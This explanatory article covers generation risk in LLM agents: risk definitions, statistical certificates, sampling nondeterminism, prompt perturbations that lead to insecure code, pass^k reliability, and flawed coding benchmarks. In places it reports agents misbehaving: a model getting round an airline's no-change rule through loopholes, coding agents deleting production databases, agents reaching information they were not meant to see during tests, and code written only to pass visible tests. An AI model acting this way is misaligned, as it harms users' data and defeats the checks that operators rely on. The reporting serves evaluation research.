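# Generation Risk in LLM Agents: How Code, Conversational and Tool-Using Agents Fail, and What Can Be Certified

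## What generation risk means

Generation risk is the chance that a system built on a large language model (LLM) produces an output it should not, such as a program with a security hole, a reply that discloses someone's bank balance, or a refund issued to an impostor. An LLM is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues. It writes by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different outputs. One success is therefore weak evidence that the system will handle later requests correctly.

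### Agents and their outputs

Most of these systems are agents, a word that had no settled meaning for years. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of it from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with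 no tool call, and a single request can involve hundreds of calls. A run is one complete execution on one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run (request, actions, tool results and final output).

Willison's definition of an agent would exclude a chatbot without tools, but much of the literature on risk uses the word more widely, for any language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and often tools, and produces text, code or actions. Agents in this wider sense fall into three broad kinds, and the practical difference is when a bad output does harm. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits, although every turn still ends with a message to the user. That code does harm only once somebody runs it, so there is time to test it. A conversational agent produces replies, which can do harm as soon as a customer reads them, for example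 by revealing a secret. A tool-using agent makes calls that cancel an order or change a record, and these take effect at once. Real products mix all three kinds. For example, a coding agent also runs shell commands, and a refund agent spends most of its time chatting.

### The definitions

Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, a paper for a 2026 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, define generation risk for agents with two long-standing notions from statistical learning, expected risk and empirical risk. They write X for the agent's input, which can include the task description, the surrounding context, the agent's memory and the state of its tools. Y is the output: a reply, a piece of code, a tool call. A risk function r takes the pair and returns a number between 0 (acceptable) and 1 (undesirable). The generation risk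 is the average of r over everything the agent receives and produces in use:

$$R = \mathbb{E}[r(X,Y)].$$

If r takes only the values 0 and 1, then R is the probability of a bad output. Zhang and Kang call r itself a "likelihood", which is a little confusing, since r scores an output that already exists. Probability enters when R averages r over the requests that might arrive and the outputs the model might generate for each one.

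Generation risk, R, depends on the requests users send as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 30% of difficult ones. If 90% of requests are routine, R is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 3.9%. If only half are routine, R rises to 15.5%, even though the agent has not changed.

Nobody can observe R directly. What an operator can do is collect n runs, score each one and take the mean,

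$$\hat R_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i),$$

which is the empirical risk. Three bad runs in 200 give an empirical risk of 1.5%. Zhang and Kang assume that the n pairs are independent draws from the same distribution that the agent will face in use, and a good deal depends on that assumption.

Generation risk also depends on what counts as one output. If each of an agent's tool calls has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, about 39% of runs with 50 calls will contain at least one bad call. Both numbers are legitimate generation risks for the same agent, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per call, per reply or per run.

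Before the term was applied to agents, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) used it in *C-RAG* for retrieval-augmented models, which look up relevant documents before they answer, and derived upper limits on the risk of such systems. Their typical r is 1 minus a ROUGE score, which measures how closely a text matches a reference answer. That works for summaries and question answering, where a reference text exists. Agents usually have no reference text, so somebody has to decide what "undesirable" means. Zhang and Kang suggest compilation failures, functional bugs and insecure use of programming interfaces for coding agents; privacy leaks, factual errors and policy violations for conversational agents; and wrongly ordered actions, missed goals and unsafe external calls for agents that use tools.

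### Three worked examples

A user asks a coding agent for a function that hashes each new customer's password before the website stores it. Hashing turns the password into a string from which a thief should not be able to recover it. X is the request together with the project files and instructions in the prompt, and Y is the code. Suppose the code calls MD5, an old algorithm so fast that anyone who steals the stored hashes can try billions of guesses per second. The function compiles and logins work, so r = 0 if r records failed tests, but r = 1 if r records insecure use of a programming interface. Both measures are on Zhang and Kang's list for coding agents.

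Suppose Anna logs in to her bank, tells its chatbot that her brother Peter also banks there, and asks whether his salary has arrived. X is the bank's instructions, the conversation so far and any account records that the software has put in the prompt. Y is the reply. If the reply contains Peter's balance, then clearly r = 1. The reply "I can't discuss Peter's account with you" is harder to score because it confirms that Peter has an account. A bank that treats the existence of a customer relationship as confidential has to score this reply 1, but a bank with a looser policy could score it 0.

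*A refund agent.* *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop's written policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. The agent must refuse requests that concern any other user, and it must list the details of an action and get an explicit yes before it changes the database. X is the request, the policy and the state of the order records, and Y is the sequence of calls and messages. Suppose a customer gives a user ID, and the agent skips the identity check but refunds the right item to the right card. Skipping the check would do harm only if someone else were using the customer's ID. In this case r = 0 if r depends only on the final database, and r = 1 if it also covers the required steps.

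τ-bench scores the end state. It compares the final database with an annotated goal state and checks that the replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can earn full marks while breaking the policy, for instance when the agent issues a return without asking for confirmation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) deals with this gap by grading every run twice, first with the task's own evaluator and then with a program that reads the final databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages. The second grader looks for seven kinds of failure, among them a repeated write that takes effect twice, and it can flag runs that the first one passed.

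### The specification behind r

The disagreements over r in these examples are about the specification, which is the written or implied statement of what the agent should and should not do. Most of it is implied. The user who wanted a password function never mentioned MD5 but expected the agent not to use it.

Writing the rules down helps, but less than one might hope. The airline in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, forbids changes to basic economy tickets. Anthropic reports in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model found two ways around this rule for customers in distress. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the ticket to a class that permits changes and then changed the flight. Each step followed the letter of the policy, but the grading rubric expected a refusal, so the runs counted as failures.

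The rubric may have been wrong. Yao and colleagues illustrate the original benchmark with a run in which the agent declines to change a basic economy ticket and offers to cancel and rebook instead, which the policy allows because the customer booked less than 24 hours earlier. They present this as the correct response. When Anthropic added to the policy that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. So changing the policy text changed the measured risk, even though the model was the same. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models, which seems sensible.

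Some policies have no single right reading. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) contains 40 return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's public return policy, such as what "unused" means for a particular item. Every request has at least two defensible outcomes. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially. The four models tested also disagreed with each other, though each agreed with itself more often than with the others. For requests like these, R is undefined until somebody picks a reading. An operator could give a score of 1 only to outcomes that no reasonable reading permits, but that r would not penalize an agent for refunding one customer and refusing the next with the same complaint.

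Mistakes in the answer key are a further problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, including wrong labels and ambiguous instructions. Measured accuracy rose significantly on the clean subset. Extra runs do not reduce the error that a faulty key introduces into the empirical risk.

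### Severity

If r is 1 for any departure from the specification, an agent that misspells a product name in one run out of a hundred has the same generation risk, 1%, as an agent that deletes the production database equally often. Rabanser and colleagues similarly criticize success rates for treating a harmless formatting error and a deleted file alike.

Their remedy is to weight violations. An LLM judge looks for breaches of a list of constraints and grades each as low, medium or high severity, with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

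$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

In Zhang and Kang's terms, this sets r equal to the weight of the worst violation in the run, and the score is 1 − R. This is an improvement, but R is still an average, so frequent minor violations can give the same R as rare serious ones. Low-severity violations in 10% of runs give R = 0.025, and so do high-severity violations in 2.5% of runs. Few operators would consider four misfiled tickets as bad as one leaked customer record. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

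More realistic weights create a different problem. Suppose r is proportional to money lost, so that losing a million-dollar database scores 1 and a one-dollar typo scores one millionth. This orders the harms sensibly, but even an uncertainty of 0.01 in R now corresponds to $10,000 per run. And if deletions happen once in 10,000 runs, a test of a few hundred runs will almost certainly contain none. It is probably more useful to define a separate r for each grade of harm, each with its own target α, the risk the operator is willing to accept.

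Severity also depends on things outside the agent. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases, at a user of the Replit platform, at DataTalks.Club and at PocketOS. In each case, the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not reach. In the paper's experiment, small open-weight models were given hazardous tasks on nine database systems with default settings. The share of trials in which protected data was permanently lost ranged from zero (of 432 trials) on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite.

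The upper figure counts lost backup copies as well as lost original records. In more than half of the trials with losses, only a backup copy of one table was lost, and the experimental setup had purged the MySQL log from which a real operator might have rebuilt the data. If only original records are counted, the worst result was 11%, on a system called Valkey. Whether a mistaken command does lasting damage can still depend on the server's backup settings. If r measures lasting damage, X must therefore include those settings, even though the agent may never see them.

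### How often, and how surely

Once r is fixed, the empirical risk measures how often the agent failed on the scored runs. People often confuse this with what can be guaranteed about future runs. Suppose an agent completes 100 test runs without a failure. Its empirical risk is zero, but an agent with a true risk of 3% would also complete 100 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so this result does not rule out a true risk of nearly 3%.

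A guarantee of this sort is called a certificate. Zhang and Kang, who try out several kinds on coding and web-browsing agents, ask for a number $\hat R_\delta$, computed from the sample, such that

$$\Pr(R \le \hat R_\delta) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here δ is the allowed probability that the certificate is wrong, often 0.05. This probability is over random samples of runs, so if many operators repeated the test on fresh runs, at most a fraction δ of them would get a limit below the true risk.

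A certificate can also give a lower bound on risk. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang et al., 2026) defines probability distributions over multi-turn conversations and computes confidence intervals for the chance of a catastrophic reply. For the worst model, it certifies a lower bound as high as 70% on the risk over those conversations. A bank's customers may never talk to its chatbot that way, so the bank cannot treat the 70% as a forecast for its own service. The same applies to a reassuring certificate of 2% based on test conversations that its customers would never have.

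## Why the same request can give a safe output once and an unsafe one the next time

A language model's output is a random draw, so an agent given the same request, instructions, files and records can act safely on one run and unsafely on the next.

### From scores to a token

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software that serves the model converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

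$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can usually change. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose the agent that writes a password function has just written the name of Python's hashing library, and the next token determines which hash function the website will use. For simplicity, assume that only three continuations are possible, each a single token. Two of them, scrypt and pbkdf2_hmac, are slow enough to protect passwords. The third, md5, is unsafe.

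| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scrypt | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| pbkdf2_hmac | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 31.1% |
| md5 | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 8.2% |

At T = 1, roughly one run in 28 produces md5, even though the request, the model and the settings are the same in every run.

Many operators also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, scrypt and pbkdf2_hmac together reach 96.5%, so md5 cannot be chosen. If the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does, they reach only 91.8% at T = 1.5, so md5 can still be chosen.

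Top-p removes unlikely tokens, whether or not they are unsafe. If the model had given the insecure function md5 the highest score, a lower temperature would have made it more likely, and at a temperature near zero the model would have produced it on almost every run.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, a method called greedy decoding. In theory the same request then always gives the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 outputs. From the 103rd, 992 outputs gave Feynman's birthplace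 as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), gave identical results down to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that it is mostly wrong to attribute the varying outputs, as is common, to the GPU's parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

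The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on how many requests are in the batch. The last digits of the token scores for one user's request therefore depend on how busy the service is. These digits affect the choice of token only when the top two are nearly tied, but that happens many times in a long output.

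The remedy is to use GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The routines are slower, however. A separate test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with them, against 26 with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the approach. An operator would also have to keep the number and version of the GPUs fixed, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing either can change greedy outputs.

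For agents, the best evidence on temperature comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It covers 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where automated tests grade the agent's fixes. Three open-weight models were each combined with two versions of the surrounding software, and the whole benchmark was run ten times for each combination and temperature. At temperature 0, the success rate still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, which was no smaller than at the recommended temperatures. One model also did much worse at temperature 0. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

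With perfect determinism, an identical input would always produce the same output, whether safe or unsafe. That would help an engineer reproduce a failure, but a change as small as a new timestamp in a tool result could still alter the run.

### How one early difference spreads

Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so once two runs differ by a single token, the model computes every later score from different text. In an agent, the difference can also reach the outside world, because a different tool call returns a different result.

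Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case, in which a model had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

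Runs of the same request usually start to differ very early. For DeepSWE-preview in one setup, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Most early differences are probably harmless changes of wording, and the first difference is only the earliest point at which the outcomes could have separated. The Django case shows that a trivial difference can lead to opposite outcomes, but the study did not measure how often that happens.

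*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which question-answering agents followed between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in ten runs of the same task, and inconsistency predicted failure. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Order matters for the refund agent because its policy requires an identity check before any change. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports the most variation on tasks that span several applications, where runs can diverge at more points.

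### Tiny changes to the prompt

Users rarely send exactly the same request twice. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested whether a difference as small as a typo can change the security of the code a model writes. Each programming task in their benchmark has one test of whether the code works and another for a specific type of security weakness. For each token of each prompt, they made 18 variants: six with one letter changed, six with three letters changed, and six with the token swapped for a similar one. They ran three open-weight coding models (CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B) at temperature 0 in five programming languages.

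In one task, the model must write a function that unpacks a tar archive, which bundles many files, into a given folder. An attacker can give a file in the archive a name such as "../../etc/passwd", so that it lands outside the folder and overwrites something important. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that checks for such names. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description, the model left out the check.

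Server noise explains little of this. Three completions of each original prompt gave different test results in only 2 of 324 cases. In a rerun at temperature 0.8, with ten completions per prompt and a significance test, changes to the prompt affected a similar share of tasks. In most positions, only a few of the 18 variants had any effect, so the exact letter mattered. Some changes helped, for instance by leading Qwen3-Coder to add a check it had previously left out, but overall the changes did more harm than good.

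Sternfeld and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would write insecure code before it had written any. They trained small classifiers on the model's hidden state (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) at the last token of the prompt. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The mean AUC was 0.753 for flaws in input handling, such as the missing tar check, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe parameter.

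The researchers argue that a check changes the shape of the whole function, so the model settles it early, while the name of an algorithm, as in the md5 example, depends on the scores at a single position in the output. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because they sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing which ones the classifiers predicted well, and each group has only nine members. They also trained a separate classifier for each kind of task, so the results do not show that a classifier would work on an unfamiliar request.

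These models are older, open and weak at this benchmark. The best of them, Qwen3-Coder, produced code that was both working and secure for between 33% and 56% of the original prompts, depending on the language. Rewording a prompt may more easily cause failures in a model that is so often close to failing than in a current frontier model. But rewording still affects newer models. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found only modest improvement in the latest models they tested.

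### Random and systematic failure

Researchers commonly describe repeated runs with two measures. If an agent completes a task with probability p on each independent run, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The chance that all k succeed is usually written pass^k. Both apply to a single task, and a benchmark reports their average over tasks.

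Averaging success rates across tasks hides the difference between an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task and one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the others | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Anyone who knew only the 90% average and calculated 0.9⁸ would report 43% for both agents. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against this and recommend computing pass^k task by task. They also point out a subtler error within a single task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is the share of all possible sets of eight runs that contain no failure,

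$$\binom{18}{8}\Big/\binom{20}{8} \approx 35\%.$$

Raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%. This shortcut gives too high an estimate on average, because overestimating the rate raises its eighth power by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

Repeated sampling can help only the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its operator can run it several times and keep an output that passes a check, provided that a good check exists and the failed attempts do no harm. The other agent will fail the same tasks however often it runs, so its operator has to change the model, the instructions or the tools, or hand those tasks to a person. Pass@k is a poor guide for an agent that sends replies or moves money, because a later success doesn't undo the harm from an earlier failure, such as disclosing Peter's balance.

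Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference directly with outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. The agent with a sampling problem scores 0.64, while the one that always fails on the same tasks scores 1, as does an agent that fails every task.

Small random failure rates add up over many runs. If each run fails with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

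$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

With r = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. With n = 5,000 it is over 99%.

Whether failures are independent affects how they cluster. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a bank's chatbot the same question on the same morning. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad reply, and usually there will be no more than two. If the chatbot instead always fails on 0.1% of questions and never on the rest, and that morning's question is a random pick from the kinds customers ask, there is a 99.9% chance that every reply is fine and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are bad. The expected number of bad replies is one in both cases, but a bank might view the two cases very differently.

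### How consistent current systems are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that all 16 answers are correct when a model answers each of the four variants four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

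The detailed scores separate random from systematic failure rather well.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort tested | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort tested | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high effort | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

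With a generous reasoning budget, GPT-6.2 Astra fails about 2% of these questions almost every time and nearly always gets the rest right. At low effort, its pass@4 is the same but its pass^4 is 6.8 points lower, so the extra reasoning seems to have removed random failures and left the systematic ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has many failures of both kinds. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

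The systematic failures are narrow. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed, it failed on exactly one variant and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A user who repeated the exact question would see such a failure consistently, while a user who reworded it each time would see it only sometimes. Whether a failure counts as random therefore depends partly on what counts as the same request.

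These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered the family score of Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.4 points. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Human raters answered 90.8% of a subset of the questions correctly on a single try, which is below the best models, and nobody measured whether they could get 16 in a row.

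Agents that carry out longer tasks do much worse. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. So most of Qwen's failures were on tasks it completed in other runs.

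Training seems to reduce random failures of this kind. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, and its average success rose to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after this training and found almost no difference in pass@20. The training apparently made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes complete. On 28 of the 104 banking tasks, however, the trained model succeeded less often than before.

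A steady overall score can hide much of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same mid-range model five times, and its score on a 100-point quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

It is less clear whether consistency improves as models get better. Kelly and colleagues found that a provider's larger models were generally more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task and found low outcome consistency throughout, with smaller models often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The measure may also explain part of the smaller models' consistency, since a model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly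 consistent.

Repeated runs show which failures are random, but they give little information about untested tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure, which accounts for there being only 20 tasks, is 7.3 points, and more runs of the same tasks would barely reduce it.

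## Functional bugs in code written by agents

A functional bug is a fault that makes a program do something other than what its user needed. The program may crash, return a wrong result or break a feature that used to work. Code without such bugs can still be insecure, but detecting security flaws takes different tests.

### How a bug gets in

A coding agent starts with a request and a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The research group Epoch AI describes a typical setup in its guide to the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The model has one tool for running commands and two more for viewing and editing files. With these it can search and read the code, make a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, until it submits its work.

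A bug can begin with a misunderstood request. A user who asks an agent to "remove inactive customers" may want them taken off a mailing list, but the agent may delete their accounts. An agent that understands the request can still overlook a case, such as an empty file or a birthday on February 29. Orlanski compared Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's Codex on a program that each had to extend in stages. At the fourth stage, Opus's code passed all 428 tests and Codex's passed 427, failing only on an unusual input that it parsed incorrectly.

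Agents also introduce bugs when they call libraries, because a model learns from examples that may be years old. If a library's developers have deleted a function, the program crashes when it first calls that function, and the agent will probably notice. If they have only changed a default setting, the program may run but give wrong results. An agent can also fix one feature and break another that relied on the old behavior. An agent that can see a failing test may write code that passes the test without fixing the underlying bug.

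### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a restaurant app needs a function that divides a refund, in cents, equally among the people who shared a bill. The user supplies two tests: 900 cents among three people should give 300 each, and 1,000 cents among four should give 250 each. The agent writes:

```python
def split_refund(cents, people):
    return [cents // people] * people
```

The double slash divides and rounds down. Both tests pass. But for 1,000 cents and three people the function returns three shares of 333, and one cent disappears. A correct version hands out the leftover cents:

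```python
def split_refund(cents, people):
    share, left = divmod(cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

For the first version, r = 0 whether r records if the code runs or if it passes the visible tests. Under a hidden test, which the agent never sees, r would be 1 if the test used 1,000 cents and three people.

The hidden test can also be wrong. The user never specified who gets the extra cent, so a test that requires 334, 333 and 333 in that order would reject an equally good function that returns 333, 333 and 334. A better test would check that the shares add up to the refund and differ by at most one cent.

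There is a 61% chance that 50 random tests will all miss a bug that affects 1% of inputs (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). But people rarely choose test inputs at random. They tend to pick round numbers that divide evenly, so both of the user's tests missed a bug that affects about two thirds of three-way splits.

### Tests as a measure of r

Compilation, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, is the check that takes the least effort. It catches syntax errors and, in some languages, values of the wrong type, but the faulty refund function would still compile. HumanEval and MBPP, the standard benchmarks of 2021, ran a handful of tests on short, self-contained functions. These tests could not show whether a change would break the rest of a large program.

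SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, grades each fix with two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that tests in the first set fail before the fix and should pass after it, while tests in the second already pass and must keep passing. The second set can catch damage to other features, but only if those features have tests. Huryn built a bug-hunting benchmark by planting 105 bugs in two production codebases, most of them real bugs that the projects' developers had once fixed. Both projects' test suites still pass with the bugs in place, which shows that ordinary test suites miss real bugs, though not how often.

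In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its best models, whose scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass could reflect memory rather than skill.

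The two faults push the score in opposite directions, and the score alone doesn't show which is larger. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, even though 93 software developers had screened the tasks before release, with three people checking each one.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that some agents also found information they were not supposed to have during the test. Epoch AI tries to prevent this by cutting off network access and deleting all project history after the date of the issue, since that history contains the human solution.

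The overly strict tests arise because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, developers write tests to confirm one particular change rather than to define what any valid solution must do. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has the same problem. OpenAI found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

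### What maintainers reject

Tests can also be too lenient. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request or PR, into the main code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

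Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

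The maintainers rejected some of these patches because the fix didn't work or broke other code, and others only because of poor style or a failure to follow the project's conventions, so the results don't mean that half of them had functional bugs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

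METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This rate is probably so far below OpenAI's 59.4% because OpenAI selected tasks that strong models kept failing, while the older models METR tested more often failed because their code was wrong. If so, faulty tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve.

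### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They list the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

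The grading addresses several weaknesses of ordinary tests. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's code, so that a different function name does not cause a failure. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. Before a task is used, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to check whether the grader rejects it.

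Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets requirements that it should be able to infer from the code. For example, if the request is to fix a bug in one part of a program and a similar part nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

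| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its announcement of the model, the best in its comparison.

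At least 49.1% of the model's solutions have no blocking fault. The true share may be higher because a solution without one can still lose points for style, so 49.1% is not necessarily the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

Some blocking faults are not functional bugs. In one task from the first version, the agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a user would see nothing wrong. The solution still failed because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line, which gives a maintainer good reason to object.

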